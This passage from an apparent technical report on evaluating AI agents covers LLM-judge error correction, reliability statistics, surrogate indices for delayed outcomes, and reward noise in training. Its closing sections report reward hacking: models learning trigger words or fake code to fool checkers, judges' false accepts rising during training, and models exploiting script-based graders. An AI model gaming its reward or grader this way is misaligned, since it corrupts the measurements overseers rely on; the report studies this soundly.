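|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and the models |
| Correction by error rates | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |

An interval 76 points wide on a scale of 0 to 100 is almost useless. The judges were poor, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the correction divides by J, so a value that small magnifies every error. The judges don't appear to have improved the PPI++ result at all. A random 10% is only 41 to 49 human votes, but by the usual formula those votes alone would give a 90% interval 24 to 26 points wide.

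Model judges often seem too inaccurate for correction to save human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct audit, and no pair did on questions with images. The true number is probably lower, because they assumed unlimited free judgements and the ideal mix of calibration cases. However, PPI++ would make better use of a random sample than the correction they tested.

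A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5's answers, 84% of its verdicts were right, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 mostly answers correctly, so a judge can be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything. When GPT-5.5 checked answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 89%, but using it required about 30% fewer human labels than a direct audit.

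A model judge can still be useful when it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate the overall average. For example, training needs a score for every episode, and human labels on 250 episodes leave the rest unscored.

### Reliability coefficients without labels

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that internal consistency can have nearly the same value for a judge that makes errors and for one that makes none. This statistic comes from educational testing and measures whether answers that satisfy one line of a checklist also tend to satisfy the others. It is tempting to assess a judge this way because the statistic doesn't need human labels, which are expensive.

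Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with its own checklist of ten claims. Each answer contained a random subset of the claims, so the correct verdict on every claim was known without human labelling. Misleading sentences on the same subject often replaced the missing claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present.

For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. Internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The 0.52 is therefore not a measure of the judge's reliability, because a perfect judge would have scored about the same.

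The 0.52 comes mostly from how Zhu constructed the answers. For a checklist of K lines with an average correlation of c between them, internal consistency is approximately

Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c)

Zhu chose the claims at random, so the average correlation between the error-free verdicts was 0.098, which gives a coefficient of 0.52 with ten lines. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate could also get the same coefficient as one with a 10% rate if the answers it scored varied more in quality.

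The same applies to the invented company's quality ratings. Their reliability was 0.64 when the standard deviation was 0.8 for true quality and 0.6 for the raters' errors. On a set of tickets where the standard deviation of true quality was only 0.4, the same size of rater error would give a reliability of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31.

The near-equality in Zhu's study was partly a coincidence. Independent judge errors would have lowered internal consistency to about 0.47, but the errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. A judge that wrongly accepts several claims in one answer makes that answer look consistently good. With data from only one judge and one prompt, no calculation can separate this effect from a real difference between answers. As in the previous section, estimating how much raters contribute to the variance requires several raters.

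With a pass mark of five claims, the judge made the right pass/fail decision for 92.8% of answers. Two other statistics in the study resemble this accuracy but need no labels. The dependability index compares how far the answers lie from the pass mark with and without measurement error. It was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the error-free verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often the decision would match one based on the whole pool, so even a perfect judge scores below 1. It was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the error-free verdicts.

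To learn about the judge itself, the company needs either correct labels or several versions of the judge's prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They add typos, line breaks and synonyms to the prompt to test whether the scores remain stable, and they treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects that the measured reliability still depends on how much the scored samples differ, as it did for the company's tickets. Varying the prompt also can't reveal an error that the judge makes with every wording.

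Running the same prompt twice is not a substitute for checking whether the scores are correct. In a pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave each answer the same score both times, which would produce a perfect coefficient no matter how many of the scores were wrong.

Zhu recommends four entries for any report on a judge:

| What to report | Values in Zhu's study |
|---|---|
| Next to any reliability coefficient, the size and spread of the set of answers | 10 lines per checklist; 180 answers to 13 questions; standard deviation of true totals 2.16; average correlation between lines 0.098 |
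| Each coefficient next to its value for error-free verdicts | Internal consistency 0.522 and 0.523; Livingston–Lewis accuracy 0.81 and 0.78 |
| The dependability index under its own name, without comparing it to an accuracy | 0.60 for the judge, 0.54 for error-free verdicts |
| False-accept and false-reject rates, overall and for each checklist line, with intervals that allow for similar answers to one question | False accepts 10.4% (5.5% to 15.5%); false rejects 0.1% (0.0% to 0.3%); 25 of the 85 errors on 5 of the 130 lines |

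Only the last entry describes the judge directly. It is also the most useful in practice, because it shows that the judge is too lenient and identifies the five lines to rewrite first.

The study used only one judge, and the task was easy because the answers repeated the checklist claims word for word. The judge's output was unusable for 30 of the 210 answers, including all the answers to two questions. Counting those verdicts as errors raises the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%. These problems limit what the study shows about Claude Haiku 4.5, but they don't affect the argument about the coefficients, which follows from what the data contain.

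### Agreement on each dimension

An overall figure can also hide a judge's failure on one criterion. Zhu cites *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026; a different Zhu). In that study, four language models made trading decisions from price data and explained them, and three model judges scored 1,000 explanations from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts near misses as smaller disagreements, and decided in advance to publish a claim only if agreement reached 0.4.

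| Dimension | Agreement among the judges |
|---|---|
| All six combined | 0.72 |
| Action coherence | 0.94 |
| Risk alignment | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty handling | 0.79 |
| Position sizing | 0.76 |
| Information use | 0.60 |
| Constraint awareness | 0.20 |

Constraint awareness means whether the explanation took account of limits on cash, exposure and borrowing. Chang and colleagues could have made claims about constraint awareness based on the combined figure of 0.72, including three statistically significant differences between the models. But they also applied the threshold to each dimension, so they downgraded those three claims to tentative.

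They suspected that the scoring instructions were too vague, so they had one judge rescore 120 explanations under a rule that required explicit arithmetic for the top mark. Qwen3-235B then replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 in first place on this dimension. Scores from one judge can't show whether the new rule improved agreement between judges, but the original ranking clearly depended on the wording.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct scores either. The researchers included 50 correct but very short explanations, which the judges scored 1.54 out of 5 on average. Another 50 that were long, confident and wrong averaged 1.44, while ordinary explanations averaged 4.35. The judges penalized explanations shorter than about 60 words, and 84% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were that short. Its low ranking may therefore reflect its style more than its decisions. The study had no human labels because the researchers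 reasoned that experts can't know how an investment will turn out either.

The invented company should measure both error rates for each policy step. Suppose it has the same number of missed cases for each of six steps and finds an overall false-accept rate of 20%. The judge could have a false-accept rate of 10% on five of the steps and 70% on the sixth, and an agent that always skipped the sixth step would then lose credit for it only about 30% of the time.

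### Several judges with the same errors

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of c, the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

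Using different kinds of judges is not a reliable way to avoid shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training run did not remove the shared errors. The paper recommends counting ten votes on each of 100 comparisons as 100 observations, not 1,000.

If the company uses several judges, it can combine their votes into one verdict per episode and measure that verdict's false-accept and false-reject rates on its calibration set. The correction then doesn't have to assume anything about whether the judges err independently, because the two rates already include any mistakes the judges share.

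## Outcomes that arrive late

The invented company's sixth component, customers still active after 90 days, comes closest to what the company ultimately wants from its support. But no log, rater or model judge can measure it for a ticket closed yesterday, because the 90 days haven't passed yet.

### Counting "not yet" as "no"

Suppose both versions of the agent keep 80% of customers for 90 days. The new version has handled 100 tickets a day for 120 days, or 12,000 tickets. Only the 3,000 from its first 30 days are at least 90 days old, so 25% of its outcomes have matured. A query that counts a ticket as a success only if the log shows the customer was active at day 90 finds 2,400 successes in 12,000 tickets, or 20%. The current version has handled 100 tickets a day for 360 days, so 75% of its outcomes have matured. The same query gives 60% for that version, which makes the new version look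 40 points worse only because it is newer.

Online advertisers face late outcomes when they predict which clicks lead to purchases. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that a click may be labeled "no purchase" only because too little time has passed, and that the most recent clicks are the least likely to have correct labels.

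With retention, the bad news also arrives first. A customer who cancels on day 20 is a certain "no", while a satisfied customer remains unknown until day 90. Suppose that customers who leave do so evenly over the 90 days and never return. The new version's 9,000 younger tickets will eventually lose 1,800 customers, and 900 of them have already left. The result then depends heavily on how the company treats the unknown cases:

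| Rule (invented example) | New version, 25% matured | Current version, 75% matured |
|---|---|---|
| Count "not yet" as "no" | 20% | 60% |
| Leave out unknown cases, keep early cancellations | 62% | 77% |
| Count "not yet" as "yes" | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Use only tickets at least 90 days old | 80% | 80% |

Only the last rule gives the right answer, and it requires the company to ignore the 900 cancellations it already knows about. If both versions had started on the same day, the first rule would lower both rates by the same proportion, which would shrink the difference between them. With 25% of outcomes matured, a true gain of 4 points would look like 1 point.

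For each version, the record should therefore give the share of tickets that have matured, their dates, and the result for those tickets alone. For the new version, the entry would be "3,000 of 12,000 matured (25%), all from the first 30 days; 80% ± 1.4 points". If the company retrained the agent on day 60, this result comes from the agent as it was before retraining.

The younger tickets still contain some information. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes how Chapelle used survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to model the delay before a purchase. The invented company could model the delay before a cancellation in the same way. In its past data, a third of the customers who leave within 90 days have left by day 30. If 6% of the new version's customers have left by day 30, the company would project that 18% will have left by day 90.

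Such methods often assume that the pattern of delays stays the same, as *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out, but a new version can change the pattern. Suppose the new version processes cancellations at once, while the current version first offers a call with a manager. Half of the departures might then happen by day 30. If the true loss were 20%, the company would see 10% on that day and project 30%, because it would still assume that only a third of departures happen by then.

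Some advertising systems start training before outcomes arrive. They record every click as a "no", add a second copy marked "yes" if a purchase follows, and try to correct for the false "no" labels. Without the correction, an agent trained this way would lose reward for its newest behaviour just because it was new.

### The surrogate index

Measuring a late outcome takes a long time even with careful records. To measure the difference in 90-day retention to within ±1 point, the company needs about 12,300 matured tickets for each version. At 100 tickets a day, that takes 123 days of tickets and another 90 days of waiting, about seven months in total. Companies therefore use a proxy, which is an early or cheap measure used in place of a late or costly outcome.

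*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several proxies into a prediction of the late outcome. The company would fit a model that predicts the 90-day outcome from early measures, using data on past customers whose 90-day outcome it knows. It would then apply the model to the customers in its trial and compare the average predictions for the two versions.

Suppose a linear model predicts 0.5 points more retention for each extra percentage point of customers who use the service within 14 days, and 0.1 points less for each extra point of repeat contacts. If the new version raises early use by 2 points and lowers repeat contacts by 5 points, the predicted gain in retention is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 points.

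The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that the company assigned tickets to versions at random, or can adjust for any differences between the two groups. The second, surrogacy, is that once the early measures are known, knowing the version doesn't help predict the 90-day outcome. The third, comparability, is that the early measures predict the outcome in the trial as they did in the historical data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that both surrogacy and comparability require a stable relationship between early and late outcomes, across versions for surrogacy and across datasets for comparability.

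Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets alone aren't enough to test these assumptions together, because nobody in the historical data used the new version and nobody in the trial has a 90-day outcome yet. To check the method, they used a job-training experiment in California whose long-term results were available. They set aside the long-term outcomes from Riverside, learned the relationship between early and late outcomes at three other sites, and applied it to Riverside. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

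The standard error shrinks because a prediction leaves out the variation that the early measures can't explain. If the company's model explains 4% of the variance in 90-day retention and the historical dataset is very large, an interval of ±1 point shrinks to ±0.2. A weaker model would make it even narrower. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an industry workshop warned about this false precision. The interval covers sampling error but not any error from wrong assumptions.

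### A proxy that rises while the outcome falls

In the company's historical data, 75% of customers log in within 14 days of their ticket. Of these, 90% are still active after 90 days, compared with 50% of the others, which gives 80% overall. The new version stops emailing updates about refunds, so customers have to log in to check on them. Log-ins rise to 85%, and the surrogate index predicts retention of

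0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 50% = 84%

But the extra log-ins come from customers who are no more loyal than before, and the missing emails annoy everyone enough to lower true retention by 2 points, to 78%. The index instead predicts a gain of 4 points.

The index failed in two ways. First, loyal customers had always logged in more, but logging in didn't make them loyal, so even if nobody had missed the emails, the index would have predicted a 4-point gain when the true effect was zero. Second, the annoyance did harm that log-ins couldn't measure. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) stresses that the first problem can arise even when the whole effect passes through the early measures.

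Using more proxies can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks but no buyers. Adding the time people spend on the website as a proxy reduces the error. In the invented example, including complaints about refunds would probably have helped.

Indexes can also underestimate effects. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* compares surrogate estimates with the results of nine long trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which the researchers attribute partly to missing proxies. They suggest treating the surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound, but this would be unsafe for the company because its 4-point prediction was too high.

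Sigerson and colleagues give several examples from real products of early results that later reversed. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, from a random group of users' feeds. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into rephrasing their searches and gradually came back less often. A bad support agent could likewise generate more messages before it drives customers away.

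Most of the workshop's 26 experts, from 15 platforms and four universities, considered such reversals rare. Microsoft, for example, found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But the workshop also concluded that there is little systematic public evidence, and companies rarely run long experiments on ordinary changes. Changes to content quality were one of the exceptions the experts named, and a new support agent is arguably such a change.

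### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms from 200 randomised tests. They predicted each user's 63-day average from the first 14 daily values, then compared the effects estimated from these predictions with those measured over the full 63 days.

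The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, 79% of the direct results were not significant, so a rule that never found an effect would have agreed 79% of the time. (The paper also reports that 86.5% of the surrogate results were not significant. With shares that far apart, agreement can't exceed 92.5%, so at least one of these figures must be slightly off.)

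The results for launches are more informative. The 63-day data supported 79% of the launches that the index recommended, and the index recommended 65% of the launches that the 63-day data supported. It never recommended a variant that was significantly worse over 63 days.

This test was easier than the invented company's problem because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so part of the outcome was already known. The company wants to know a customer's status on day 90, which no early day contributes to directly. Zhang and colleagues also argue that Netflix could make up for missed launches by running about 53% more tests, each lasting two weeks instead of two months. This is a good argument for a company with hundreds of small changes to test, but it doesn't help one deciding on a single new agent.

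### How sample size changes the best proxy

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, learn from how proxies behaved in earlier experiments. In each experiment, the new version has a true effect on the late outcome and a true effect on the proxy, but the company observes only a noisy estimate of the proxy effect. Proxy quality is the correlation, across experiments, between the estimated effect on the proxy and the true effect on the late outcome:

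quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise-to-signal ratio)

The true correlation is between the two true effects. The noise-to-signal ratio is the variance of the sampling error in the proxy's estimated effect, divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. Noise increases the spread of the estimates without making them follow the outcome more closely, so it lowers their correlation with the outcome.

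The invented company considers two proxies for the 90-day outcome. Proxy A, whether the customer is still active after 30 days, is closely related to that outcome but changes little from one version to the next. Proxy B, whether the customer goes 7 days without writing again, changes more but is less closely related.

| Invented example | True correlation | Noise-to-signal ratio | Quality | Quality with 16 times the data |
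|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.9 | 8 | 0.9/√9 = 0.30 | 0.9/√1.5 = 0.73 |
| Proxy B | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.5/√1.5625 = 0.40 | 0.5/√1.035 = 0.49 |

A trial with 16 times as much data has noise ratios one-sixteenth as large, which helps A much more than B. B is better in the small trial, but A overtakes it once the trial is about 2.8 times as large. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero, quality also determines how often the proxy gets the direction of the effect right. A is right 60% of the time in the small trial and 76% in the large one, while B improves only from 63% to 66%.

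This kind of trade-off seems common. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a recommendation system. Metrics that detected effects more often tended to correlate less with the long-term outcome. The early value of the outcome had the highest correlation but was the least likely to detect an effect.

Tripuraneni and colleagues extend the formula to weighted combinations of proxies. They choose non-negative weights that sum to one and maximise the quality of the combination, the same calculation investors use to get the highest return for a given risk. Two proxies that largely duplicate each other don't both get large weights.

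Suppose the true effects on A and B have a correlation of 0.45 and their sampling errors are independent. If each proxy is scaled so that its true effects have a variance of one, the best weights in the small trial are 22% for A and 78% for B, which give a quality of 0.47. With 16 times the data, the best weights are 67% and 33%, which give a quality of 0.77. In both trials the combination is better than either proxy alone. But a combination needs proxies with different errors. When Hardy and Kim pooled ratings of lessons from several language models, the combined ratings were even less aligned with what pupils later learned.

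Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 experiments with a recommendation system, choosing the weights on three quarters of them and evaluating the weights on the rest. Their combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single proxy. This isn't surprising, since their method maximises quality. But it also scored higher, 0.666 to 0.611, on a measure that the earlier method maximises, which counts how often the proxy and the long-term outcome significantly agree and subtracts how often they significantly disagree. The results have no intervals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. By the formula above, a quality of 0.302 would give the right direction only about 60% of the time.

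### Errors that the proxy and the outcome share

The true correlation is hard to estimate because past experiments measured the proxy and the outcome on the same customers. If one version happened to get more loyal customers, both measures would look better for that version. The observed covariance between effects is therefore the covariance of the true effects plus the covariance of the sampling errors. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model to remove the sampling-error part.

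In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) shows that removing error covariance can make the choice of proxy worse. In his example, candidate A has a true covariance of 1.0 and an error covariance of 1.0, while B has 0.8 and 0.4. The observed values are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. A perfect correction reduces the gap to 0.2 but doesn't reduce the noise from the limited number of experiments, so ranking the two as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

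This happens only if better proxies also tend to have larger error covariances. Provenzano tested this on 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the retailer Zalando. He measured each proxy's effect on one random half of the customers and the outcome's effect on the other half, so that the two shared no sampling error. The ranking from these split estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking by shared error. But most of the candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics, and for those 14 alone the correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

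In simulations based on the Zalando data, the uncorrected method ranked 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for one that removed the shared error completely. The best method corrected only for noise in the proxy and ranked 85% correctly. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero, the uncorrected method fell to 60%, so its advantage depended on that error being informative. Tests on held-out experiments produced nearly the same order of methods, though none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

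Provenzano's finding challenges the assumption that a more accurate estimate of the true correlation leads to a better choice, but it doesn't contradict the quality formula. His simulations also rank proxies by true correlation alone, which would put the invented company's proxy A above B at any sample size, whereas the quality formula favours B in a small trial.

In Provenzano's results with only 20 simulated experiments, the best ranking came from the correlation between the sampling errors, which mostly reflects how closely the two measures are related among individual customers. This method may appeal to a company with few past experiments, but that relationship can mislead. In the log-in example, loyal customers logged in more, yet a version that increased log-ins lost customers.

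### When the next version is an agent that learns

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects in past and future experiments come from one common distribution. They found no significant evidence against this in their data, but acknowledge it may fail where conditions change a lot. Other studies choose experiments to make the assumption more plausible. Zito and colleagues group similar experiments, mostly minor adjustments to an algorithm, and *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 Netflix tests chosen because they resemble the tests the new proxy would inform.

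The experts at the workshop generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only for the kind of experiment it came from. A small change to an agent's prompt may resemble earlier changes, but retraining can alter the agent's tone, reply length, tool use and refund decisions all at once. If the proxy is part of the reward, the agent may also learn to raise the proxy directly.

The invented company can test this on its own history. Suppose it has compared twelve pairs of versions whose 90-day outcomes are now known. Nine involved prompt changes, and the latest three involved retrained agents. The company fits the surrogate index on the nine and uses it to predict the gains for the other three. On average, their actual gains are 1.1 points lower than predicted. Each measured gain has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the interval around this average is at least ±0.6. If the shortfall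 also applies to the new version, its predicted gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.4, and the company can no longer be confident that there is any gain.

It can also check whether early measures still predict late outcomes for customers of the new version. In the log-in example, 90% of customers who logged in under the old version were active after 90 days, but only 83% under the new one. With 3,000 matured tickets for each version, this drop is clear, whereas the 2-point fall in overall retention has an interval of about ±2 points.

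Both checks are harder if the agent keeps learning from live tickets, because it will have changed by the time its outcomes mature. Sigerson and colleagues note that a long experiment with a changing algorithm measures the effect of a sequence of versions. The company could freeze a copy of the new version and give it a small random share of tickets until enough outcomes have matured. That would show whether the proxy worked for this version, but it would be weaker evidence about an agent that has continued to learn. The record should list the kinds of change for which the company has tested the proxy, and label the proxy's link to 90-day retention "unknown" for any other kind.

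## Blind spots and errors the agent can exploit

A confidence interval describes the quantity an instrument measures, which may not be the one the company cares about. At the invented company, the model judge marks the identity check as present in 83% of 20,000 transcripts. The interval is only ±0.5 points, but it describes how often this judge marks the check as present, while the company wants to know whether its agent keeps strangers out of customers' accounts.

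### Three gaps between the score and the goal

A measure can apply its criterion incorrectly. For example, the company's policy requires the identity check before any change to an account, but the judge often gives credit for a check that comes after the change.

A criterion can also misstate the goal. The policy requires the customer's name and date of birth, which a former partner also knows. The agent can follow this rule and still give the former partner access to the account.

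Finally, the reward has a blind spot when something matters to the goal but doesn't affect any component. Suppose the agent copies each date of birth into the ticket's notes, where every contractor can read it. The reviewers who look for serious breaches would miss this because they read the agent's replies but not the notes.

More labelled transcripts help only with the misreading, because an expert who applies the policy more carefully than the judge will notice the late checks. The same expert will still approve the reply to the former partner, because it complies with the policy. To find that problem, someone has to judge the account's safety by a standard other than the policy. Nobody will find the dates of birth until someone thinks to open the notes.

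### Random errors shrink the learning signal

If a check's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly good, they shrink the training signal by the factor introduced earlier, J = 1 − a − r, where a is the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate. A good reply earns 1 − r on average and a bad one earns a, so if a share t of the replies in a group is good, the group's average reward is a + Jt. Training reinforces each reply according to its distance from that average:

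good reply: (1 − r) − (a + Jt) = J(1 − t)

bad reply: a − (a + Jt) = −Jt

A perfect check would give 1 − t and −t. Random errors multiply both values by J, which is 0.7 for the company's judge. If J is zero, the agent learns nothing, and if it is negative, the agent learns to prefer bad replies.

The factor is exact only if training subtracts the average and does nothing else. The common scheme also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the judge's errors change. If only 10% of replies are good, this judge passes 27% of them. In a large group, the standard deviation then rises from 0.30 to 0.44, leaving 47% of the signal instead of 70%.

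In experiments, models often learn well from a much weaker signal. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of math problems. With all the rewards correct, it reached 75.9%.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) explains why randomly reversing the rewards of whole groups does so little damage. Reversing every reward in a group exactly reverses what the model learns from it. If this happens to a random share p of groups, with p below one half, the average update keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2p. On programming tasks, reversing up to 20% of groups lowered scores by less than 1 point on average, although the interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.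 Errors in individual replies did more harm. Reversing 10% of whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing 10% of individual replies lowered it to 0.864, a figure based on only two training runs.

This tolerance has exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was still 0.4. In another study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from the training setup, which lacked a commonly used limit on the size of each update. False rejects and false accepts aren't fully interchangeable either. In a third study with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors.

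A score can also rise when the algebra predicts no learning. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the benchmark's problems were already in the model's training data. Lv and colleagues used the same benchmark and a related model, so the loss of only 4 points may not generalise.

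### When the agent can trigger the error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker and used it to train small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The researchers then made the checker accept any response that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong.

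When the word was a polite opening, the model learned to begin with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model learned to write imitation code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming language, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with the perfect checker.

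Once nearly every response contains the polite word, nearly every response earns the reward. The rewards within a group then no longer differ, so learning stops. The imitation code does more damage because it replaces the arithmetic, and training reinforces it over responses that calculate properly.

The initial error rate didn't predict either outcome. A flaw that few responses trigger at first has a low false-accept rate, but training can make those responses common. Egashira and colleagues also found that one error pattern caused collapse, while a similar pattern with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

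These flaws were artificial, but real checkers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 5 of 10 training runs against a model judge collapsed. Not every false accept is exploitable, though. In another study, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points. The models didn't learn to trigger more false accepts over 800 steps, and their accuracy on other tests hardly changed.

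Agents can also learn to avoid false rejects. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese. An English-speaking customer would notice this change, even though an accuracy score doesn't measure it.

| Error | What it depends on | Error rate during training | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only whether the result is truly good | Stays the same | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score |
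| Systematic, but the agent can't trigger or avoid it | The task | Changes if the tasks change | Gradual or limited loss |
| Avoidable false reject | The response | Falls | Delay and new habits |
| Exploitable false accept | The response | Rises | Plateau or collapse |

The factor J describes only random errors, but Cai and colleagues note that a real checker's errors can depend on the content of the response.

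### Old error rates stop holding

In the invented company, the judge's false-accept rate of 20% is an average over two kinds of bad transcript. In 10% of the bad transcripts, the identity check comes too late, and the judge accepts 92% of these. The other 90% contain no check, and the judge accepts 12% of them. The judge accepts 90% of the good transcripts, so the agent earns slightly more reward on average for a late check than for a timely one.

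Suppose late checks become common during training, while the judge stays exactly the same:

| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with a timely check | 90% | 60% |
| Late checks among bad transcripts | 10% | 90% |
| False-accept rate | 20% | 84% |
| J | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Judge's pass rate | 83% | 88% |
| Pass rate corrected with the old error rates | 90% | 97% |

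The judge's pass rate rises by 5 points while the true rate falls by 30. Correcting the pass rate with the old error rates gives 97%, which is even further from the true 60%. With 20,000 transcripts, sampling the tickets adds only ±0.7 points of uncertainty to the 97%.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of drift in models that answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, and a model judge decided which criteria an answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

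With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These estimates are conservative because all three models had to agree, although the three could share mistakes.

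The 65% is the share of new credits that are wrong, not a false-accept rate, so it can grow even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. For example, if 100 new credits are right and 64 are wrong, the share is 39%. If the model later has fewer real improvements left to make, 34 right credits and the same 64 wrong ones would give 65%. But there is other evidence of harm. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

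About 36% of the wrong credits were for answers that met only part of a criterion, as with the late identity check. Another 35% were for content that the answer only implied or left out, and 29% were for content that was only related to the criterion. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many. The invented company could split its criterion in two, so that the judge first looks for the identity check and then decides whether it came before the account change.

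It isn't clear how far these findings apply to agents that use tools over many steps, because Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on agent tasks in their search, which they completed in September 2026. The evidence about agents comes from audits, including one in which 13 leading models exploited script-based graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

### Passing the tests without being usable

A stronger judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the model before and after training with the stronger judge. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original (on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi). The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward the presence of content, which favours long answers with many claims,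 though the evidence for this is only correlational.

Software projects show the same gap, because a code change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR reviewed 15 of its code changes by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none that a project could accept without further changes.

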